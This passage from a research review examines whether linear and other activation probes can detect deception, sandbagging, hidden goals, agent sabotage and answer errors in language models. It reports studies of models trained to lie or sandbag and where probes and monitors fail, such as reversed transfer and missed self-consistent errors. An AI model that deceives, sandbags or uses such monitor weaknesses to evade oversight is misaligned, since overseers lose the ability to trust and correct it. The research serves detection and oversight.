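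Apollo also reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses (its recall) at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

False alarms are another weakness. Natarajan and colleagues report that Apollo's probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that combining the scores of many tokens into one caused errors. In follow-up work, such probes often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

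### Reversed scores in smaller models

An independent replication reproduced nine of Apollo's published AUROCs from the released scores, then ran a harder test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three Apollo datasets (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging) instead of the instructed facts, and tested on the other two. Mean AUROC within a dataset was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model, but it was 0.468 over the 30 tests between datasets.

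Transfer from role-play to sandbagging was much worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. At 0.157, the honest response gets the higher deception score in about 84% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive response. The standard errors were below 0.02, so chance does not explain this. The probe must be using something that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

The five reversed results do not hide good transfer elsewhere. Without them, the mean of the other 25 tests is still only about 0.52.

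A difference in format may explain part of the reversal. The role-play data contain free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging data contain multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 or more in every model, even the 1-billion-parameter one, so some simple feature may separate honest from deceptive answers in that dataset.

These results do not contradict Apollo's, because the replication changed both the model and the training data. It also reused responses written by Llama-3.3-70B, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies and may not have represented them as false.

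Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo's training method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with responses the model had written itself. The mean AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on a part of the MASK benchmark where the model contradicts known facts under pressure. On sandbagging, a probe trained on similar data did well in the 70-billion-parameter model but was close to chance in the smaller one. This difference is consistent with an effect of model size, although the two models also differ in family and training.

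Cooney and colleagues provide broader evidence that a lie detector's performance depends on the model. They tested four detectors, including an Apollo-style probe, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions after prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The more capable models were not always larger, since the capability index ranks Llama-3.3-70B below Qwen 3.5 2B, a much newer model.

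The choice of layer may matter too. The replication probed each model about a quarter of the way through its layers, around layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B, and obtained 0.157 from role-play to sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, obtained 0.606 with the same model and pair of datasets at layer 15, which they chose because it had the best transfer between domains in the analysis by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues. A reversed score at one layer is therefore not a fixed property of the model, though other details of training may also contribute to the difference.

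### Restricting what the probe can use

Yoo and Skapars asked whether probes fail because the useful information is missing or because training picks the wrong direction. They trained probes on Apollo's role-play data and tested them on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, Report and Confirm.

Yoo and Skapars started with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the training activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 100 of these directions, called components. Probes trained on each target dataset with only these components reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the components contain enough information to detect deception in all three datasets.

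Yoo and Skapars then searched for a smaller set of components that transfers. Starting with none, they tried adding each of the 100 components, training a probe on the role-play data each time, and kept the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. They repeated this until the gain was 0.001 or less, which typically gave 8 to 15 components. The probe's weights came entirely from role-play data, but the search used target labels to choose the components. They measured AUROC on target examples held out from the search, and they treat the result as an upper bound on transfer rather than a fair test.

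A second method used no target data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. No component scored above 6. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

| Target dataset | Full activations | Components chosen with target labels | Components chosen by description | Share of the gap closed by description |
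|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 | 25% |

The gap is the difference between the first two AUROC columns. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on Confirm, which left too little room for a useful comparison.

The large gain on Report shows that a probe can fail to transfer even when role-play and insider trading share a usable direction. A probe restricted to the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred about as well as the original. Using the components that best separated the target classes could do worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. This could happen if a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, because the probe takes the sign of each weight from role-play.

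The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether removing the selected components changes the model's behaviour, so the descriptions may not capture what the components do.

### Benchmarks of lie detectors

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains honest and deceptive responses in six scenarios. Some of the lies are prompted, and others come from models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest responses) close to 0.5.

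Poor probe results on models trained to lie are hard to interpret because the models might not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still represent it as blue, but it might also have changed its belief or learned to repeat the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they believed their statements were false.

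They therefore trained 13 models that reveal a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word endings in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models, median balanced accuracy was 0.52 for the Apollo-style probe and 0.65 for a new probe trained on conversations that include a follow-up question about lying. The detectors' median balanced accuracy had been 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies in the corresponding original models. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, though it had an advantage because the models were selected for having readable beliefs.

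The Apollo-style probe also failed when researchers only prompted a model to keep the gender secret, so training a model to lie is only part of its problem. The follow-up probe still performed well when the model was prompted, which suggests that the training itself matters for that probe.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also found that probe performance depended on the model. Probes trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty gave clearly raised scores on many evaluations for one sandbagging model, Cedar. For another, Oak, scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had received the password that restores its normal performance. On noughts and crosses, however, the probes tended to score Cedar's correct moves as more deceptive than its deliberate mistakes.

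Reversals are also common across a wider range of lies. After competing in a lie-detection contest in 2026, the research group EleutherAI tested five linear probes on 28 kinds of data, including factual lies, secret keeping and sandbagging. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one other. The group's final entry used one linear probe, and only for conversations with tool calls in which a separate language model had found no factual claims to check.

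### Falsehoods, sabotage and hidden goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better transfer with a narrower target and far more varied data. They look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. Their training dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. The label for nearly every conversation follows from the conversation itself or from well-known facts. For example, if a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant then says it passed, the statement can be labelled a knowing falsehood without further evidence about the model's beliefs.

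Most of the conversations end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is false if the earlier reply was deceptive and true if it was honest. At test time, the researchers add a similar question, supply both "Yes" and "No" as answers, and use the difference between the probe's scores for the two. Even a very different task therefore ends in a format the probe was trained on.

They compared four kinds of probe, only one of which is linear. The linear probe averages logistic regressions from several layers, each reading one token. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines many layers and tokens.

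The sabotage tests used agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Some were instructed to pursue a hidden side task as well as the user's task. The probes had to distinguish steps taken once the side task had begun from earlier steps in the same runs and from steps in honest runs. Because the earlier steps count as negatives, a probe cannot do well just by detecting the side-task instruction.

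The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two benchmarks of agent sabotage. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. On SHADE-Arena, all four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of each other in most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89 and the two most complex probes scored 0.98.

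Some choices in these tests were specific to the benchmarks. On BashArena, the researchers asked whether the agent had acted "towards a hidden side task", because less specific questions gave false positives in long runs. A developer who did not know what kind of sabotage to expect would have trouble choosing such a question. The text monitors also could not see the agents' instructions, but those instructions may have influenced the activations that the probes read.

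Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested falsehoods that a reader could not detect from the conversation alone. One test used models developed in China, which sometimes give true answers to politically sensitive questions and sometimes false ones. All four probes scored at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a language-model judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so it gives little evidence about partial falsehoods.

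Another test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The axial probe separated false denials of the hidden goal from honest denials of goals the model did not have, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms in mathematics.

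These results differ from the near-chance results of Cooney and colleagues partly because the tests differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues used AUROC instead of balanced accuracy, and kept only lies that a monitor could recognise in the model's written reasoning. The axial probe is also not linear, so its success doesn't show that one direction would be enough. A simple baseline, the model's own relative probability of admitting or denying the falsehood, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

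### High-stakes conversations and grammar

Some properties are easier to label because they depend on the text rather than on the model's beliefs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training messages, and the researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool calls and conversations about mental health.

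The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. The best type learns how much weight to give each token, but averaging over tokens worked almost as well. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

The design made transfer somewhat easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers removed cases it marked as ambiguous. They checked samples by hand and found good agreement with the labels, but the probes may still have learned GPT-4o's labelling criteria for high stakes. Individual words also caused errors. The probes classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

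The signal does not depend on English, though. In a 2026 student project, Wiryadi translated the test data into Indonesian, which the probes had not been trained on. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 in Gemma 3 12B.

Grammar allows a more systematic test, because linguists can make pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they break a particular rule. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained mean-difference probes on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a transfer as successful if the probe was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

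In one experiment, a probe was trained on each of 40 datasets and tested on all 40. The datasets covered different kinds of error, such as a verb that does not agree with its subject. For probes applied at the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out tests within the same kind of error lowered the average by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the success came from transfer between different kinds of error.

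Probes trained on grammar worked on other grammar datasets in 56% of tests, but on datasets about truth, plausibility or a similar property in only 11%. Li and Kim also trained probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. This lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the probes were not simply detecting how probable a sentence was.

Transfer between languages varied by model. Probes trained on English did nearly as well on French, German, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in the Llama models, but their success rate fell sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Even a direction shared across many tasks can be too weak for a useful detector, since a probe can count as successful with modest accuracy. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged about 67% on English and about 61% on the other languages, even when trained and tested in the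 same language.

### What deception datasets share

Deception datasets have no equivalent of a grammatical rule to determine which responses count as deceptive. In most of them, the model says something that conflicts with what it is presumed to believe, and a prompt or earlier training gives it a reason to do so. The datasets differ in their evidence that the model holds the belief and in the form the lie takes.

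*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A character's answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the ordinary assistant's. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, so that a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

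In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies in 12 settings, including flattery, false explanations of an answer and deliberately bad chess. They compared each model's answers with and without pressure, and a GPT-5 judge then changed about a quarter of the labels. The table compares how several datasets define a deceptive case.

| Study | A deceptive case | What determines the label |
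|---|---|---|
| Apollo's training data | an unfinished fact after an instruction to be deceptive | the instruction |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained models | a denial of a hidden behaviour | the belief in the model's written reasoning |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, training data | a claim to have answered accurately after a false reply | facts in the conversation or common knowledge |
| von Klinski and colleagues | a flat-earther character's denial that the Earth is round | the ordinary assistant's answer |
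| Hopkins and colleagues | a poor chess move when winning would lead to shutdown | a judge that sees the answers given with and without pressure |

There is no obvious reason to expect a probe for one of these labels to work on all the others. Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is itself several different things. They trained probes with many pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, and the choice of pair explained about 71% of the variation in performance. The best single probe averaged 0.721 over ten datasets. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, and a pair about lying under pressure raised the score on MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. They chose these pairs after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gain.

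The limits of linear probes do not fully explain poor transfer. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned entire language models to detect lies, which allows far more complex rules than a linear probe. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. A detector trained on one kind of lie in which a model denies having an ability transferred well to chess sandbagging, while one trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie did.

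But the gains Yoo and Skapars made on insider trading show that poor transfer does not prove the datasets involve different internal states.

Some statements may be wrongly labelled as lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a public-relations officer may hold different beliefs in that role, in which case its false statement is not a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers but behave normally with free users. The axial probe detected the model's false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 when it was talking to business customers, but only 0.75 when it gave the same denial to free users. If the model represents the goal as its own only when serving business customers, its denial to free users is sincere and the probe is right not to flag it.

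## Control experiments on what a transferring probe reads

A correctness probe trained on trivia may work on arithmetic because the model represents wrong answers the same way in both tasks, or because something simpler accompanies wrong answers in both. For example, models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a probe that measured only confidence would transfer between many tasks. The table lists the main rival explanations and a control experiment for each.

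| What the score may depend on | How this could produce a good score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's own capacity | A probe with enough weights can fit arbitrary labels | Train the same kind of probe on random labels |
| Output confidence | Models tend to give wrong answers lower probabilities | Compare the probe with output probabilities, or remove confidence from the labels |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | The verdict usually agrees with the correctness label | Test on answers where the two disagree |
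| Difficulty or familiarity of the question | Models fail more often on hard or obscure questions | Use the question's text or another model's activations, or compare answers to the same question |
| Wording and length of the answer | Wrong answers may be fragments or have an unusual format | Train a classifier on the visible answer |

### Probe capacity

The random-label control comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A flexible probe could succeed by memorising which words are nouns and which are verbs, even if ELMo represented no grammar. Hewitt and Liang therefore added a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict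 these tags. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task could come from its greater ability to memorise, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

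Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, because a probe can learn random tags more easily from activations that identify each word clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers now design control labels to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed activations taken from a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ by position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded the control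 probes' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A transfer test rules out most memorisation, because memorised labels for trivia questions don't help with arithmetic. Probes trained on shuffled labels are still a useful check, since an arbitrary direction can separate two groups by luck. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports how much a correctness probe's score rose during a conversation on answers that stayed wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was 0.383 for the real probe and close to zero for the shuffled-label probes. But in tests on three other models, the rise for 29% to 59% of the shuffled-label probes was at least as large as for the real probe.

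### Output confidence

Output probabilities require no training and no access to activations, so a probe should at least improve on them. Orgad and colleagues found that probes from other tasks rarely do, and even probes trained on the target task may not. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares probes with confidence measures on computer code. For DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the best confidence measure had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence did better, with 0.703 against the probe's 0.677.

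Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used a stricter control that removes confidence from the labels before training. The probe's target is the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael first predicted the loss from the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector:

predicted loss = a + b × (highest next-token probability) + c × ‖h‖

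The probe then learned to identify tokens whose actual loss was higher than this prediction. To evaluate it, Carmichael calculated the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss while holding confidence and vector length constant.

In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation was 0.514 without these controls and 0.289 with them. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 44% to 76%). Some of the remaining correlation reflected information that was also available at the model's output. When Carmichael trained a small network to predict loss from GPT-2's last layer and also controlled for that network's predictions, the correlation fell to 0.140.

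The controlled correlation varies between models. It was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. It can also fall below that limit during training. In Pythia 1.4B, it dropped from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, although the model's predictions kept improving.

The 60.3% figure does not measure how much of a correctness probe's score comes from confidence, because token loss measures how surprising each word is, which can be high in a true sentence and low in a false one. On a set of fluent falsehoods, Carmichael's probes had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57.

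Carmichael also tested transfer by applying probes trained on Wikipedia text to three question-answering benchmarks. The probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of cases. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors were ones that the probe flagged and the confidence monitor missed. But random flags would also catch some errors that the confidence monitor misses. On ordinary text with GPT-2, random flags caught 13.0% of errors this way and the probe caught 14.9%. Carmichael did not calculate the random figure for the question-answering benchmarks, so the results there do not show that the transferred probe does better than random flagging.

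### Errors that a model repeats

If confidence explains a detector's success, the detector should fail on confident mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated such mistakes by sampling 15 extra answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

The experiments used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each test set combined errors of a single type with an equal number of correct answers. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. Semantic entropy, one of the other detectors, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and both datasets.

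| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true, when asked | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Transferred probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

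Every detector does worse on self-consistent errors, and the probe's drop is larger when it is transferred. The probes tested on self-consistent errors were also trained on them, so a lack of training examples does not explain the drop. But the transferred probe still does much better than output probability on these errors, so it must use something besides that measure of confidence.

The last row of the table combines the original probe with one trained on a different model's activations as that model processes the answer. This works because the errors that models make consistently tend to differ from one model to another. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The second model can also hold more relevant knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent science errors, a probe on the 70B Llama alone had an AUROC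 of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own activations.

The problem persists in larger models. Tan and colleagues found that in the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The errors that remain in larger models are therefore harder to detect on average.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

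A related possibility is that correctness probes detect whether the model would judge an answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered mathematical questions and questions about film actors. Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model to judge whether each was correct, and dropped pairs with an uncertain judgement.

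The model's verdict on an answer usually agrees with whether the answer is correct, so the informative cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher. Lu trained mean-difference probes on correctness labels alone, then transferred them from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for ranking them above the rejected correct answers.

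Lu then calculated a separate direction for each property from the average activations of the four groups. In the formulas, C and W stand for correct and wrong answers, and E and R for endorsed and rejected ones:

w_verdict = ½[(μ_CE − μ_CR) + (μ_WE − μ_WR)]

w_correct = ½[(μ_CE − μ_WE) + (μ_CR − μ_WR)]

Each difference compares two groups that share one property and differ in the other. On the conflicting cases, the verdict direction transferred in all eight tests, predicting the verdict with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44 for predicting correctness, so it usually ranked incorrect cases above correct ones. The gap between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted the scores for the answer's length and probability, so the verdict direction measures more than output probability.

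In the conflicting cases, correctness is always the opposite of the verdict, so a correctness direction that also contains some of the verdict can easily score below 0.5. These results therefore do not mean that correctness probes are usually wrong. On ordinary answers, where correctness and the verdict usually agree, a verdict probe would catch many errors but miss those the model endorses, which probably include many of the self-consistent ones.

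### Difficulty and familiarity

A probe can also predict errors from the question alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. If a model knows science better than history, a probe can predict errors by recognising history questions. Two-option questions are easier to guess correctly than open ones, so a probe can use the question's format. Some datasets mark right answers as wrong, for example by accepting only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, and a probe can learn which types of question have this fault.

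Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own success that other models' activations lack. They gave the same questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded activations at the end of each question, before the model answered. To predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and others on the activations of Llama, Gemma and a text-embedding model. Llama's activations contain no direct information about Qwen's internal state, so a probe trained on them has to use properties of the question or Llama's own chance of success.

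The experiments used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematical problems (MATH and GSM1K). On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. In an analysis that added a fourth model, Qwen-3-32B, the difference in AUROC between the probe on a model's own activations and the best probe on another model's ranged from −0.014 to +0.021 on the factual datasets.

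This does not rule out private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of the original models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe could therefore predict Qwen's success by detecting Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing the same probes, without retraining, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

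On this subset, the probes on a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of the three original models and three factual datasets. The reported advantage of about 5% is a share of the remaining gap to a perfect score. In AUROC, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 for these models when Qwen-3-32B was included. The published figures imply that the models' own probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, so the private signal is real but far too weak for a monitor.

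The disagreement test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If a probe on Llama partly detects Llama's success, that signal predicts the wrong result for Qwen on every question where the two models' results differ. But such a signal is itself private information about Llama, so the comparison still supports the claim that models have private information.

A model's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics, even on problems where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, the other models' probes often did better, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend mostly on its structure, which any of the models can represent, whereas success on a factual question depends more on which facts a particular model has learned.

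Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns. Probes on these lists kept 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. They also kept 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic, but fell to chance on GSM1K. Much of what the probes use on factual questions is therefore available from the subject of the question alone.

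The study did not test transfer between datasets, but its results suggest why probes often transfer among factual tasks and fail on word problems. Obscure names can signal an unfamiliar subject in any trivia dataset, but a phrase like "savings account" in a word problem does not show whether the calculation is hard. The probes read only the question, so the results don't apply directly to probes that read the answer.

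### Answer wording and length

The study of reasoning errors found that probes reading an answer have some access to its wording. Whether a probe uses that wording depends on how right and wrong answers differ.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments, then compared probes with a classifier trained on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they transferred both to new data, the classifier did at least as well as the probes. On a 4-billion-parameter model, with correctness judged strictly, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without access to activations.

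A classifier using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, transferred better than any probe when predictions were made before the model had written anything. Labels based on shared keywords were unreliable, marking 15.7% of answers correct when strict judging marked only 5.5%. These labels depend partly on the answer's wording, so any probe that detects wording can predict them, and Villuri and colleagues found that this false signal persisted when probes were transferred.

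They then designed a task in which the answer's wording could not help the probe. The model reads a set of premises and a conclusion, then answers only YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid, and each of the others contains one change that makes it invalid. The arguments have 30 logical structures. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, so this is transfer to a new structure within one skill.

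Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, but the gap between its YES and NO logits was usually larger for valid conclusions. The table shows how well different kinds of information separated valid from invalid conclusions for this model.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.500 |
| A general-purpose text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
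| A probe when the model sees only the conclusion | 0.817 |
| The gap between the YES and NO logits | 0.887 |
| A probe when the model sees premises and conclusion | 0.964 |

The probe's advantage over the logit gap was 0.076, but only 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one, where both methods were close to perfect. Even these small gains may come partly from training, since the probe learned from labelled examples and the logit gap requires none.

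In the smallest model, most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was present in the output. The model answered YES every time because its logit gap was always above zero. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Villuri and colleagues also found larger gains in a second task, where the model had to track an ant's moves on a grid and say whether a stated final position was right. The stated position alone was uninformative, since a probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. On short paths, the logit gap scored 0.587 and the probe scored 0.704, an advantage of 0.118. On longer paths, neither did much better than chance. Activations may therefore be most useful when a model has partly solved a problem but its output is still unreliable.

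### What survives the controls

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides the best evidence for an internal signal that both survives a text control and transfers. Kazei compared correctness probes with four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, year and topic. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was more accurate than the best of these classifiers by 25 percentage points on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and by 21 points on TriviaQA. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's advantage was only 4 points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA. Model size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its probe's advantage on PopQA was only 6 points.

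The Llama model also refused to answer many questions, and these refusals were counted as incorrect, so its probe could have been detecting refusals. With refusals excluded, the gains were still 21 and 18 points. Kazei then tested each probe on two other datasets without retraining. In Llama, the average advantage over always guessing the more common label fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 points. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the transferred probes did worse on average than this baseline.

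Carmichael found almost no signal in Llama 3.2 3B, the same model in which Kazei found the strongest one. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Carmichael predicted token loss after removing output confidence, while Kazei predicted whether answers were correct in the instruction-tuned version after removing features of the question. The signal that transfers in Kazei's tests could therefore still be confidence.

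Comparing answers to the same question holds its difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on models that reuse the same layers several times. A probe on activations, output probabilities and question features picked the correct attempt in 69% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% without the activations. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 69% figure is 58% to 79%.

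A signal that measures only confidence can still be useful to a monitor, because confidence is related to error in many tasks and a probe can read it before the model finishes its answer. A probe with a small average gain can also help in the cases where the model fails. Of the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B misjudged, the probe of Villuri and colleagues classified 63% correctly. But if output probabilities work equally well, a developer has little reason to train a probe, and neither method can be trusted on errors the model makes with high confidence.

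### Controls that a transfer claim needs

To show that a transferred probe detects errors, researchers need to test rival explanations on the same transfer. They should train a text classifier on the source task and test it on the target task without retraining, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. The probe should also predict errors on the target task better than the model's output probabilities do, including the gap between the probabilities of the possible answers when there are only a few. Training probes on shuffled labels shows how often a meaningless direction would do as well. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty, and scoring self-consistent errors separately shows whether the probe works on confident mistakes. Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect a signal that the model does not use, and researchers can settle that only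 by intervening on the activations.

Published studies seldom include all of these controls. Kazei thinks researchers most often omit the comparison with question features. Carmichael points to two 2025 studies that predicted correctness from activations during reasoning without controlling for output confidence. Orgad et al. and Moreno Cencerrado et al. both included baselines, but neither separated correctness from the model's own verdict.

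Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, add that many studies rely on unrealistic synthetic statements. Using more plausible statements, they only partly confirmed earlier findings, and generalising to text written by the models remained difficult.

Deception probes also need to be compared with an output baseline, because such a baseline did about as well as the axial probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal tests.

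## Comparisons of probe weights between tasks

Some researchers compare the probes' weights as well as their scores. They train one probe per task on the same layer and token position of a model, then compute the cosine similarity between each pair of weight vectors. They interpret high similarity as a sign that two tasks share an internal state, and low similarity as a sign that each task has its own. When a transfer test shows that a probe fails on a new task, comparing the weights is meant to explain why.

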